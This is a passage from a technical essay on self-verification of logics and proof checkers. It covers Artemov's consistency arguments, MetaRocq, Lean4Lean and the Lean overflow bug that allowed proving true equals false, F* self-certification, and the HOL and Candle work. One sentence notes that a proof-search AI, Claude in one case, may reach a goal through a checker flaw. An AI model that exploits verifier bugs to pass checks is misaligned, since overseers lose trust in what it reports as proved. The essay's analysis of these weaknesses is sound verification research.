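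Coquand knew of only one earlier machine-checked proof of the second theorem, Paulson's, but Saitou and Noguchi had finished theirs in Lean in September 2024. It covers every consistent system that includes a weak fragment of PA and has a checkable list of axioms, and its main results contain no AI-generated code. Writing derivations in a formal system defined inside Lean is tedious, so they mostly avoided it. They showed that a statement is true in every model of the axioms, then used the completeness theorem to conclude that it has a derivation. Their library also includes Löb's theorem and Robert Solovay's theorem that the general laws about □ that PA can prove are exactly those that follow from D1, D2 and the formalised Löb's theorem.

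### What a system can still prove

□φ only means that a proof exists somewhere. If the reasoner has the proof in front of it, Löb's theorem is no obstacle. Write t : φ for "t is a proof of φ", which a program can check. For any particular t and φ, PA proves

`t : φ → φ`

If t is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication t : φ → φ follows. If t isn't a proof of φ, PA can check it and prove that t : φ is false, so the implication still follows. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this explicit reflection and traces the idea to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. Proof assistants work this way when they check a proof they have and then accept the theorem. Explicit reflection gives a reasoner no reason to trust proofs it hasn't found yet.

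PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for every formula. Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves the consistency of any finite set of them. By Tarski's theorem, PA can't define truth for all arithmetical formulas, but for each n it can define truth for formulas of complexity at most n, where complexity roughly counts how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. For proofs whose formulas all stay within that bound, PA can show that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so the last line can't be 0 = 1.

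The same method gives a reflection principle for each finite fragment W: if W proves φ, then φ. A reasoner based on PA can thus trust all its future proofs up to any limit it fixes in advance. But no single statement it can prove covers every limit. If PA were equivalent to one of its finite fragments, it would prove its own consistency, so no finite set of its axioms can replace the full list. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, also proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments. Saitou and Noguchi haven't yet mechanised the bounded truth definitions that the argument for PA needs.

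### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Since 2019, Sergei Artemov has argued that PA can prove its own consistency, and that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem. Artemov doesn't dispute the theorem, only the formula. The usual consistency formula is

`for all x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1`

Inside PA, "for all x" can't be restricted to the ordinary numbers. PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Since PA doesn't prove the formula, there is a model in which one of these extra elements meets the definition of a proof of 0 = 1. It isn't a real proof, because real proofs are finite. Artemov concludes that the formula is stronger than consistency.

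Artemov replaces it with an infinite list of statements: 0 is not a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. PA can prove each by a calculation, but so can an inconsistent system, which proves everything. Artemov therefore asks for a selector proof, a notion developed in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). It consists of a computable function s and a single PA proof that s always works:

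`PA ⊢ for all x, s(x) : "x is not a proof of 0 = 1"`

Given a derivation x, the function s finds the most complex formula in x, picks a bounded truth definition that covers formulas of that complexity, and builds a PA proof that every line of x is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, x doesn't prove it. Grobner extends the method to ZF.

This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem because PA has only proved "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves" from that statement would give the usual consistency formula, but that step requires a reflection principle. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a proof compact if all the proofs it relies on fit in one finite fragment of PA. PA proves a reflection principle for each of its finite fragments, so a compact selector proof would let PA prove the usual consistency formula. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact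 proofs of consistency. Artemov's proof isn't compact because it needs more complex truth definitions for more complex derivations.

PA can't use this method to prove the consistency of the system formed by adding PA's usual consistency formula to PA as an axiom. But in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) found infinitely many sound systems stronger than PA for which the method does work.

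The most damaging objection is that a silly selector satisfies the same formula. Grobner describes a selector that takes x and checks whether it is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the selector writes out the calculation as a proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1. If it is, anything follows from the contradiction, so the selector extends x to a proof of the same conclusion. PA can prove that this selector never fails. But every system with a checkable list of axioms and a little arithmetic can prove the same about its own version, even if the system is inconsistent. PA's proof of the formula is therefore no evidence that PA is consistent.

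Artemov accepts that the silly selector exists and excludes it by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the selector. This requires human judgement, but he points out that the argument from Gödel's theorem does too. J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial consistency formula that PA does prove, and logicians reject it because it doesn't express consistency properly. Artemov's reply is fair as an account of what counts as a proof of consistency, but it doesn't help a machine that can check only the formula.

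Critics raised similar points in 2019 on FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* compared a version of Artemov's idea to Rosser's formula and called it very weak. Artemov answered that this version wasn't the real proposal. Riki, in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that the real proposal was only an informal proof of the same thing. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought such constructions had long been known and recalled a similar, unconvincing attempt by Michael Detlefsen.

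Artemov overstates the result when he also claims that it removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. A reasoner that has a derivation can check whether it ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line, but a reasoner deciding whether to rely on proofs that it or its successor will find later doesn't have those derivations yet. It has to get from "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "no x is a proof of 0 = 1", and PA can't prove this implication.

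## Verifying the proof checkers of Rocq and Lean inside themselves

Gödel's theorem stops Rocq and Lean from proving that their own rules are consistent, but not from proving that a program applies those rules correctly. MetaRocq includes a checker for Rocq and a proof, written in Rocq, that the checker applies Rocq's rules correctly. Lean4Lean is a younger project to do the same for Lean in Lean.

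### The rules and the program

Both projects describe the logic twice. The first description is an inductive definition of the typing relation, in the same style as the two rules that defined `even`. The rule for applying a function looks like this:

`if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : A → B and Σ; Γ ⊢ u : A, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t u : B`

Another rule, called conversion, lets a term of type A also have type B if A and B compute to the same thing. These rules define which typings are valid but don't give a procedure for finding one, especially since conversion can apply at any point.

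The second description is a program, which we can call `infer`. Given the term t u, it finds the type of t and computes until a function type A → B appears. Then it finds the type of u, tests whether that type agrees with A, and returns B. Two theorems can connect the program to the rules:

```
Soundness:     if infer(Σ, Γ, t) = T, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T
Completeness:  if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : T for some T, then infer(Σ, Γ, t) returns a type
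```

Neither theorem shows that the rules are consistent. If they allowed a proof of a contradiction, a sound and complete checker would accept it. The rules therefore still have to be trusted, and *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) describes verifying the checker as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. This leaves a sceptic with much less to read. According to Sozeau, Rocq's kernel in 2021 had about 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C, and people reported a way to prove a contradiction at least once a year. MetaRocq's definitions of typing and computation are about 1,000 lines long.

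The treatment of universes shows how much the two descriptions can differ. Every type in Rocq has a type of its own, called a universe. Universes come in levels, because a universe that contained itself would lead to a contradiction. Users normally write `Type` without a level, and Rocq collects constraints such as u < v between the levels. Under the rules, a set of constraints is consistent if some assignment of whole numbers to the levels satisfies all of them. For example, u = 0, v = 1, w = 2 satisfies u < v and v < w, but no assignment satisfies those two constraints and w < u.

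A program can't try every assignment, so it treats the constraints as arrows in a graph and looks for a loop that would put a level below itself. MetaRocq includes a proof that this search gives the right answer, so its developers could replace the search with a faster one and redo only that proof.

### From confluence to principal types

MetaRocq's version of Rocq's logic is called PCUIC, the Polymorphic Cumulative Calculus of (Co-)Inductive Constructions. "Polymorphic" means that one definition can work at many universe levels, and "cumulative" means that a type in one universe also belongs to every higher one. Inductive types include numbers, lists and trees, while co-inductive types cover infinite data such as streams.

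Before verifying a checker, the MetaRocq team had to prove some basic properties of PCUIC's rules. The first major result was confluence, which means that whenever a term can compute in two ways, both results can compute further to a common term. For example, (1 + 1) × (2 + 2) can become 2 × (2 + 2) or (1 + 1) × 4, and both can become 2 × 4.

The proof uses a standard technique that defines a larger kind of step, which can carry out any selection of the computations available in a term at once, and a function ρ that carries out all of them. After any large step from a term t, one more large step can do the remaining computations and reach ρ(t), so any two results of a large step from t can both reach ρ(t). Local definitions made this proof much harder in PCUIC, because a definition can itself compute while other terms are using it.

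Confluence implies that if two function types A → B and A' → B' compute to the same thing, then so do A and A', and so do B and B'. The proof of type preservation, the theorem that a term keeps its type as it computes, depends mainly on this fact. Suppose a function takes an input of type A, and conversion has changed its type from A → B to A' → B'. We can then apply it to an input of type A'. When the application computes, that input replaces a variable of type A in the function's body, which is safe only if A and A' compute to the same thing.

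Type preservation fails only for programs that pattern-match on co-inductive data. This is a known defect of Rocq, so the theorem excludes such programs.

The last result is that a term has a principal type. Cumulativity can give a term many types, and the principal type is below all the others. To check that t has type U, a program can find the principal type and test whether it is below U. In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues proved confluence but only conjectured type preservation and the existence of principal types. Sozeau reported proofs of both the following year.

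### A checker that returns proofs

The hardest part of the checker is the conversion test, which decides whether two terms compute to the same thing. *MetaRocq: Metaprogramming and Mechanization of Rocq in Rocq* (2025), a talk by the project's developers, presents it as a function called `isconv`. The function takes two terms, with proofs that they are well typed. Its type requires it to return either a proof that they are equal or a proof that they aren't, so Rocq would have rejected a definition that gave a wrong answer.

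`isconv` computes each term just far enough to expose its outermost symbol, then compares the parts. Two function types are equal if their input types and output types are equal. If the input types differ, the theorem about function types provides the proof that the whole types differ.

The 2020 checker was proved sound but not complete. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) added a proof of completeness, and work on that proof exposed a mistake in Rocq itself. When a Rocq `match` takes apart a value such as a list, the `match` records universe levels for the list type. The typing rule required the value's levels to equal the recorded ones, when it should have allowed lower ones too. Computation can lower a value's levels, so a well-typed `match` could become ill-typed.

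The soundness proof had not revealed this, because a checker that rejects too much is still sound. Rocq's developers fixed the problem in version 8.14 by changing how the system represents `match`.

### Erasing the proofs

To run the checker at a useful speed, the team translates it from Rocq to OCaml. Rocq's long-standing command for this, extraction, was unverified, and at first it produced code that OCaml's type checker rejected. The team changed the checker's definitions to avoid the problem, then set out to verify extraction too.

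Its main step is erasure, which replaces every type and proof in a program with a dummy symbol, □ (not the provability sign). After erasure, `isconv` no longer needs typing proofs as input and returns only yes or no. By the correctness theorem, if a complete, well-typed program t evaluates to v, then the erased t evaluates to a value that matches v. If v is a number, the erased program returns the same number.

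The difficult cases are programs that inspect a proof. For instance, a program might use a proof that n = m to turn a list of length n into a list of length m. Rocq allows this only when the proof can't influence the result. A proof of an equation has only one form, so the erased program can skip the inspection.

Erasure produces an untyped program. By 2024, the team had also verified the translation from there to an intermediate language for OCaml's compiler. Users still have to trust the compiler itself. (Some HOL systems have a proof that reaches machine code, described in "Formalising higher-order logic inside itself".)

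### What MetaRocq assumes

One of the two large assumptions behind MetaRocq's proofs is strong normalisation, which says that every well-typed term eventually stops computing, whatever order the steps happen in. MetaRocq adds this as an axiom and uses it only to prove that the conversion test terminates.

Nobody can prove this axiom in Rocq unless Rocq is inconsistent, because the axiom implies Rocq's consistency. Tan and Forster (2025) give the argument for this implication in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*. If `False` had a proof, the proof would compute to a final form, which would still have type `False` by type preservation. But a final value of a datatype must start with one of the type's constructors, and `False` has none.

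People can prove normalisation for weaker systems. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) recounts that Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner certified a complete checker for the Calculus of Constructions in 1997, with a proof of normalisation. That calculus has no inductive types, so it is much weaker than the logic they used to study it.

Sozeau and colleagues argued in 2020 that if one of their assumptions failed, Rocq's theory would have a far more serious problem than a faulty checker. I find this only partly convincing, because a logic can be consistent without being strongly normalising, and Lean's appears to be an example.

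The second assumption concerns recursion. Rocq's kernel has a component called the guard checker, which rejects definitions like this one:

```
Fixpoint boom (x : nat) : False := boom x.
```

`boom` calls itself on the same input forever. If Rocq accepted it, `boom 0` would be a proof of `False`. MetaRocq treats the guard checker as an oracle, an unspecified function that returns yes or no. It assumes that this function has some basic properties, for example that a recursive definition that passes still passes after a few steps of computation. The normalisation axiom then covers every definition the oracle accepts.

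Tan and Forster explain that the real guard checker is about 1,000 lines of OCaml that several people have relaxed, tightened and repaired since 1994, and that it has no exact specification. They have rewritten it faithfully in Rocq, as a first step towards proving anything about it. The guard checker remains a weak point. Rocq's changelog for version 9.1 lists a fix for incorrect guard checking, an error that MetaRocq's theorems could not have caught.

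### What MetaRocq leaves out

The most important feature missing from MetaRocq is eta-conversion, the rule that a function f is equal to the function that takes x and returns f x. MetaRocq also omits Rocq's module system and an older form of universe polymorphism called template polymorphism. Without eta-conversion and template polymorphism, the verified checker can't handle most of Rocq's standard library. It can check smaller developments, including the opening part of a library for homotopy type theory, which treats types as geometric spaces. The proof also doesn't cover the fast evaluators behind `vm_compute` and `native_compute`.

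In September 2025, the developers were still working on eta-conversion, the guard checker and a faster verified test for universe constraints. They were also adding sort polymorphism, which lets one definition serve for both propositions and ordinary types, along with the constraints that control it. Rocq 9.2, announced in March 2026, added further support for those constraints (Rocq, 2026).

MetaRocq has kept up with new Rocq releases. MetaRocq (2026) lists a package for Rocq 9.2, published in June. But MetaRocq's release notes, *v1.5 9.1*, label a new phase of erasure unsafe and unverified. This phase replaces a datatype with code the user chooses, such as a fast library for large integers in place of unary numbers.

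### Lean4Lean: the checker first, the proofs later

Mario Carneiro took the opposite approach with Lean4Lean. It began as a complete checker that could handle real Lean projects, and the proofs are catching up. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, compared it with the C++ kernel on one processor thread:

| Library | C++ kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own code | 37.0 s | 44.6 s | 1.21 |
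| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 s | 45.7 s | 1.40 |
| Mathlib and everything it depends on | 44.5 min | 58.8 min | 1.32 |

Lean4Lean is fast enough for projects to use as a second check, and it is stricter than the C++ kernel in places. Both kernels add large numbers with fast built-in arithmetic, but Lean4Lean first confirms that the definition of addition satisfies the expected equations. It also leaves out the kernel feature that runs compiled code, which has the same weakness as `native_decide`.

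Lean4Lean is separate from Lean's C++ kernel but not really independent of it. *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's description, says that Lean4Lean derives directly from the C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs. Carneiro sees an advantage in this, since a proof about Lean4Lean is also evidence about the C++ kernel.

### What Carneiro has proved and what remains open

For his proofs, Carneiro translates Lean's `Expr` trees into a simpler type with six constructors instead of twelve. A single relation, Γ ⊢ e ≡ e' : α, means that e and e' are equal terms of type α. A term has type α if it is equal to itself at that type.

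Carneiro has proved several basic facts about this relation. Extra hypotheses never spoil a typing, replacing a variable with a term of the right type preserves typing, and the type of a well-typed term is itself well typed. Other facts that the verification needs are still conjectures:

- **Unique typing:** if a term has types α and β, then α and β are equal.
- **Definitional inversion:** two function types are equal only if their parts are, two universes are equal only if their levels are, and no universe equals a function type.
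- **Strengthening:** removing a hypothesis that nothing mentions doesn't affect whether two terms are equal.

Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis contained proofs of unique typing and definitional inversion, but they depended on a lemma whose proof was wrong. The argument sorted typings into numbered layers and required that substituting a term from layer j into one from layer i give a result in layer max(i, j), but the result could be as high as layer i + j. Carneiro still believes both properties hold, though they are now conjectures. In September 2026, *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, which translates Lean's logic into a framework for checking proofs from different systems, still assumed forms of unique typing and universe inversion.

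These facts are easier to prove for Rocq because PCUIC defines computation and equality on raw terms, before any typing. The MetaRocq team could therefore prove confluence first and build on it. Lean's proof irrelevance rule makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal. Applying it requires knowing the types of both terms, but typing depends on equality through conversion, so neither can be defined before the other.

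Some Lean terms also never stop computing. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a short, well-typed proof that computes forever, and Carneiro shows that it can send Lean's equality test into an endless loop. Carneiro therefore can't copy MetaRocq's normalisation axiom, which would be false for Lean. Non-termination doesn't make Lean inconsistent, however. Carneiro's thesis proved Lean 3 consistent relative to set theory with extra axioms, by an argument that needs neither termination nor unique typing. The argument doesn't directly cover some features added in Lean 4.

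Lean4Lean avoids this problem with fuel, as the square root function did earlier. If the checker's main functions call one another more than 1,000 levels deep, it stops with an error. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib. The theorems then take the form "if the checker returns an answer, the answer is right", so proving them doesn't require a proof of termination.

Carneiro has proved theorems of this form for the checker's four central functions, including the equality test and the function that infers types, but the proofs rely on the open conjectures. They don't yet cover inductive types, or the step that adds a new definition or theorem to the ones Lean has already accepted. Lean's numbers, equations and conjunctions are all inductive types, so part of the check is still unverified for almost every theorem in Mathlib.

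### The bug that a failed proof exposed

The unfinished verification has already uncovered a way to make Lean accept a false theorem. To save time, Lean stores a 64-bit summary with every expression. Twenty of the bits record how far out the expression's variables refer, and a value of zero means that none of them refer to anything outside it. Lean can then skip substituting for outside variables, since that would change nothing.

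Carneiro tried to prove that this stored number is always correct, and asked what happens when it gets too big for 20 bits. Lean did test for overflow, but the test used the command `panic!`, which prints an error message and then carries on with a default value. The default was zero, so Lean treated an enormous expression full of variables as if it had none.

A variant of the bug affected universe levels. The level max(0, u) equals u, and so does the result of wrapping u in max(0, …) repeatedly. After 2^24 (about 17 million) wrappings, the summary overflowed and Lean no longer detected the u inside. It could therefore treat u and v, each wrapped this way, as equal, which makes any two levels equal, including 0 and 1.

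Universe 0 contains Lean's propositions, and universe 1 contains ordinary types such as `Bool`. If the two universes are equal, `Bool` is a proposition, and `true` and `false` are two proofs of it. By proof irrelevance, `true` equals `false`.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find this overflow, since nobody writes expressions 17 million layers deep. Lean's developers changed the code so that an overflow crashes the program, which prevents the exploit but leaves a gap in the verification. Lean's logic still uses the old definition, in which the stored number always fits in 20 bits. Carneiro's proofs falsely assume that this number is correct for every expression, however large. The running program never reaches a counterexample, but that can't be proved within the logic.

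### Comparing the two

| | MetaRocq | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Core of Rocq, but not most of its standard library | All of Mathlib |
| Speed | Practical for fairly large programs | 1.2 to 1.4 times the C++ kernel's time |
| Soundness of the checker | Proved | Partly proved; inductive types and new definitions still missing |
| Completeness | Proved | Impossible, because Lean's typing is undecidable |
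| Main assumptions | Strong normalisation, guard checker | Unique typing and related conjectures, one false assumption about overflow |
| Effort | About 250,000 lines by a team of 15 | Mainly one researcher |

About 150,000 lines of MetaRocq concern the properties of PCUIC, and only 20,000 concern the checker itself. Most of the work therefore goes into understanding the rules, and the team has to redo some of it whenever Rocq's developers add a feature.

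Lean4Lean is more useful today for someone who wants an independent check of a large proof. MetaRocq offers far stronger evidence that its checker follows its rules, but only for a smaller language than the one Rocq users work in.

### Could a faulty checker approve itself?

Rocq's existing kernel checks MetaRocq's proofs, and Lean's existing kernel checks Lean4Lean's, so a bug in either kernel could lead it to accept an invalid proof of correctness. In the version of Lean with the overflow bug, somebody could have proved that `true` equals `false` and then deduced both that Lean4Lean is correct and that it is incorrect. The kernel would have accepted both theorems.

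The worry is smaller when people write the proof in good faith. Sozeau and colleagues point out that Rocq's critical bugs are very hard to trigger by accident, although a malicious developer could exploit them. To let a faulty correctness proof through, a kernel bug would have to occur exactly where the proof goes wrong. This reassurance doesn't apply to a search program that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts, because a bug may be its shortest route to the goal, as the gap in Guard's lecture notes was for Claude.

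Lean4Lean can check its own source code, but any bug it has inherited from the C++ kernel would affect its check as well as the kernel's. A checker that other people have written from scratch, such as nanoda in Rust, protects better against programming mistakes, but it can't protect against a flaw in Lean's rules, because it follows the same rules.

A stronger answer is to check the proof in a different system. Strub, Swamy and colleagues, in *Self-Certification*, did this for the core type checker of an early version of F\*. Like Lean, F\* lets programmers put a program's specification into its type. The method has four steps:

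1. Write the F\* type checker in F\*, with a type that requires every answer to come with a valid typing derivation.
2. Run the checker on its own source code, which produces a derivation showing that the code has this type.
3. Export the derivation to Coq and have Coq check it.
4. Apply a theorem about F\*'s typing rules, also proved in Coq, to conclude that the checker meets its specification.

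In step 2, a possibly faulty checker is run on itself, but nobody has to trust the result because Coq checks the complete derivation line by line. If a bug in the F\* checker had let it approve bad code, the derivation would contain an invalid step and Coq would reject it. A bad derivation could get through only if it also exploited a bug in Coq.

Coq has to do this only once. Users can then run the F\* checker by itself, without exporting a derivation for every program. Strub and colleagues suggest using it where running Coq would be impractical, for example to check code received over a network just before running it. Users still have to trust that Coq's kernel checked the certificate correctly, that F\*'s rules were stated correctly in Coq, and that the .NET platform runs the checker correctly.

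## Formalising higher-order logic inside itself

MetaRocq and Lean4Lean each compare a checker with a set of typing rules, and users still have to trust the rules. Higher-order logic (HOL) is simple enough that researchers have proved, in HOL itself, that its rules derive only true statements from true statements. They have also extended this result to the machine code of a working proof assistant. To do this, they first had to define what a HOL statement means.

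### Types as sets, terms as elements

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, used HOL4 to formalise the logic of HOL Light, a related proof assistant with a very small kernel. The inner and outer logics are therefore almost the same. The inner logic's types and terms are trees:

```
type  =  Tyvar string | Tyapp string (type list)
term  =  Var string type  | Const string type
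      |  Comb term term   | Abs term term
```

`Tyapp "bool" []` is the type of truth values, and `Tyapp "fun" [a; b]` is the type of functions from a to b. `Comb` applies a function to an argument, and `Abs` builds a function. Equality is the only primitive constant, and HOL Light defines the rest of logic from it. For example, "P holds for all x" means that P equals the function that always returns true.

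The notation (thy, h) |- c means that c is derivable from the hypotheses h in the theory thy, which lists the available types, constants and axioms. Kumar and colleagues define this relation inductively, with HOL Light's ten inference rules and one more that lets a derivation use the theory's axioms. One of the ten, called EQ_MP, says:

`if (thy, h1) |- p = q and (thy, h2) |- p, then (thy, h1 ∪ h2) |- q`

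The meaning function sends each type to a non-empty set and each term to an element of its type's set. It sends the type `bool` to the set {True, False}, a function type to the set of all functions from its argument type's set to its result type's set, and the equality sign to actual equality between elements.

By Tarski's theorem, HOL cannot define truth for all its own statements. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving their universe of sets as an unspecified type U with an unspecified membership relation `mem`. Their theorems assume only that `mem` obeys some of Zermelo's axioms for sets, such as the axioms that every set has a power set (the set of all its subsets) and that sets with the same members are equal.

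A statement c is valid, written (thy, h) |= c, if it is true whenever the hypotheses are, in every interpretation that satisfies the theory's axioms. The soundness theorem is then:

`if mem obeys the set axioms and (thy, h) |- c, then (thy, h) |= c`

The proof is by induction on the derivation, with one case for each rule. For EQ_MP, take any interpretation that satisfies the axioms, and any values for the variables that make everything in h1 and h2 true. By the induction hypothesis, p = q is true, so p and q denote the same element of {True, False}. The other premise, p, is also true, so this element is True, and q is true.

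Most of the work is in substitution, which can accidentally change a term's meaning. For example, a function might take an x of type A, then an x of type `bool`, and return the first one. HOL treats these as two different variables because their types differ. If a user replaces A with `bool`, they become the same variable, and the function returns its second input instead. The kernel must rename one of them to prevent this. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, verified an earlier version of the logic, and the main lemma about this kind of substitution took 377 lines. Kumar and colleagues needed 47, plus 166 for two lemmas about translating terms into a form without variable names.

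### HOL with and without infinity

Soundness doesn't imply consistency. If no interpretation satisfied a theory's axioms, every statement would count as valid, even x = y for two unrelated truth values x and y. To prove a theory consistent, one has to construct an interpretation that satisfies its axioms, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this can't be done inside HOL for all of HOL.

Harrison got around this in two ways, by weakening the inner logic and by strengthening the outer one. HOL Light has three axioms. Roughly, the first is that a function is determined by its values, the second is that an operator can choose an element with a given property if there is one, and the third is that some type is infinite. Without the third axiom, finite sets are enough to interpret every type, and natural numbers can represent finite sets. In Kumar and colleagues' version, n is a member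 of m if the nth binary digit of m is 1, counting from zero on the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it represents the set with members 0 and 2, while 0 represents the empty set. The outer HOL has natural numbers, so it can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

Full HOL needs a universe that contains an infinite set, its power set, the power set of that, and so on. Any single type in HOL gets only finitely far up this sequence, so none can hold all of it. Harrison therefore added an axiom for a larger universe to HOL Light and proved full HOL consistent in the stronger system. Under this axiom, the universe has room for an infinite set, and the power set of any set smaller than the universe is also smaller than the universe. The proof files covered both results, and users could switch between them by rearranging comments.

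Both proofs use HOL, so neither would reassure someone who doubts HOL itself. But the finite version is good evidence against mistakes in the rules. It covers all ten, and a kernel that failed to rename variables during substitution could derive a contradiction using only truth values.

In Harrison's finite version the axiom of infinity is false, so theorems with that axiom as an assumption are trivially true. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by leaving the universe unspecified. Their consistency theorem for full HOL also assumes that some set in the universe is infinite. HOL4 can neither prove nor refute that such a universe exists, and they don't have to add any axioms to it.

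### Why definitions are harder

Harrison left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and wrote that adding them seemed "straightforward enough". These rules need a different kind of proof from inference rules, which only have to preserve truth in whatever interpretations exist. A definition adds an axiom, and a bad axiom can leave the theory with no interpretation. Kumar and colleagues call a definition sound if every interpretation of the old theory extends to one of the new theory without changing the meaning of anything already there.

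To introduce a constant, the user supplies a term as a witness and proves a property of it. From x = 5, for example, the user can prove x > 3 and then introduce a constant c whose only axiom is c > 3. The soundness proof interprets c as 5, but nobody can prove c = 5 in the new theory. Kumar and colleagues' earlier version, *HOL with Definitions* (2014), stored each constant's definition inside its syntax tree, which tied the constant's meaning to the witness. The 2016 version keeps a separate list of definitions, so c can mean any number greater than 3.

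The rule requires every type variable in the witness to appear in the constant's type as well. This side condition prevents the old HOL bug in which `c` meant "any two things of type α are equal". It is needed because, in the semantics, a constant's meaning can depend only on the sets chosen for the type variables in its own type. Since `c` has type `bool`, it gets a single truth value, and no single value fits every choice of α.

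A type definition makes a new type from part of an old one, such as the type of numbers below 3. It adds the new type, a function in each direction between the two types, and two axioms relating these functions. HOL types can't be empty, so the user must first prove that the chosen part of the old type has at least one element. The soundness proof takes about 400 lines, compared with 200 for constants and 40 for each rule that only declares a new name. Kumar and colleagues say the argument for types is not much more complicated but has more parts to check.

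They also found several errors in the formal semantics of ProofPower, another HOL system. Its developers had written the semantics in the early 1990s without proving anything about it, and have since corrected the errors.

Users can also add arbitrary axioms, and no theorem can show that this is safe. The consistency theorem therefore covers only theories that start from HOL's three axioms and add nothing but definitions and new names.

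### From the rules to a program

Harrison verified a detailed but imperfect model of HOL Light's kernel, which is about 400 lines of OCaml. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes this as the earliest known example of a theorem prover verifying its own implementation, but notes that nobody had verified the translation from OCaml to the model. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two of OCaml's own loopholes. One was "object magic", a feature that bypasses the type system protecting `thm`. The other was that strings could be modified after they were created, so a program could change what a finished theorem stated.

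Kumar and colleagues replaced OCaml with CakeML, a dialect of ML whose behaviour is defined exactly in HOL4. They first wrote each kernel function as an ordinary function in HOL4's logic, closely following the OCaml code. They then proved that any theorem these functions return from well-formed input is derivable by the inference rules.

An automatic tool then translated the functions into CakeML. For example, one of the ten inference rules, ASSUME, lets us derive any statement from itself. Its CakeML function checks whether the input has type `bool`. If it does, the function returns a theorem with the input as both its only hypothesis and its conclusion. Otherwise, the function raises an error.

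In HOL4, the CakeML code is a syntax tree, just as the inner logic's formulas are. For each function, the tool proves that running the tree according to CakeML's definition gives the same result as the original HOL4 function. Nobody has to trust the tool, because HOL4 checks each proof.

The last step is compilation. The CakeML team has proved in HOL4 that the machine code from its compiler behaves like the source program, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. To compile the proof assistant, the team evaluates the compiler inside HOL4's logic, which produces a theorem that the compiler, given this program, outputs this particular machine code.

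### Candle's theorem

A proof assistant also has to run programs that its users type in, such as new tactics. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) presents Candle, a version of HOL Light that consists of the verified kernel and an interactive system built on CakeML. Candle compiles the user's input to machine code and runs it.

Other HOL systems rely on ML's type system to stop user code from forging theorems. The formal definition of how CakeML programs run includes very little about types, so Candle's developers had to prove this protection separately. Candle type-checks all code before running it and rejects any code that would build a theorem without going through the kernel. The developers proved that code which passes these checks can only handle well-formed theorems. For the proof, they added some type tests to the kernel functions. The compiler removes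 these tests because they don't affect the result, so they don't slow Candle down.

No proof can show that Candle never prints a false theorem, because users can make it print any text. The kernel therefore has its own output channel. When a user calls `Kernel.print_thm`, the kernel writes the theorem to this channel, along with all the definitions and axioms in force. The format is hard to read but unambiguous.

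The end-to-end theorem covers any run that starts with Candle's machine code correctly loaded in memory. In such a run, the program never crashes with a type error, whatever the user types. Everything that appears on the kernel's channel is a statement that follows, by HOL's rules, from the definitions and axioms printed with it. The theorem doesn't cover the more readable display that people normally use.

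It also depends on several assumptions:

- HOL4 checked the proof correctly. HOL4 isn't verified, although Kumar and colleagues note that users can export its proofs to an independent checker. Abrahamsson has built a verified checker for one such export format, using Candle's kernel.
- The processor behaves as the formal model of its machine code predicts.
- The C code that connects Candle to the operating system works as described. This includes the function that receives the kernel's output, which CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* tells users to edit if they want to send the output somewhere else.
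- For derivable statements to be true, there must be a universe of sets that obeys Zermelo's axioms and contains an infinite set. ("Getting from provable to true by assuming more" takes up this step.)
- The printed axioms are acceptable. A user can add a false axiom, and Candle will correctly report what follows from it.

Kumar and colleagues hoped that the verified system would one day recheck the proof of its own correctness. In 2019, *Metamath Zero* described a practical obstacle. Candle's kernel was based on HOL Light, while the proof was in HOL4 and used many idioms the kernel couldn't handle.

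### Using Candle

Candle reads the same version of OCaml's syntax as HOL Light and, according to the CakeML project, accepts most tactic proofs unchanged. It loads much of HOL Light's basic library, but the missing parts include the help system, the searchable database of theorems and the proof-search tactic `metis`.

Other difficulties come from differences between CakeML and OCaml. OCaml has one function that compares values of any type, but in Candle, programmers must use a separate one for each type. They also can't use OCaml's `open` command, which lets a file refer to another module's contents by their short names. Abrahamsson's team had to write replacements for OCaml's arithmetic and text formatting libraries. The CakeML compiler can produce code for six processor architectures, but Candle runs only on x86-64 machines with Linux.

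Candle compiles user programs to machine code, whereas HOL Light's users mostly run theirs as OCaml bytecode, which is usually slower. Candle's largest measured advantage comes from the verified compute function described earlier. In *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025), Abrahamsson and Myreen copied that function to HOL4 with only minor changes. This made evaluating part of the CakeML compiler inside HOL4's logic about ten times faster. Building Candle uses the same kind of calculation.

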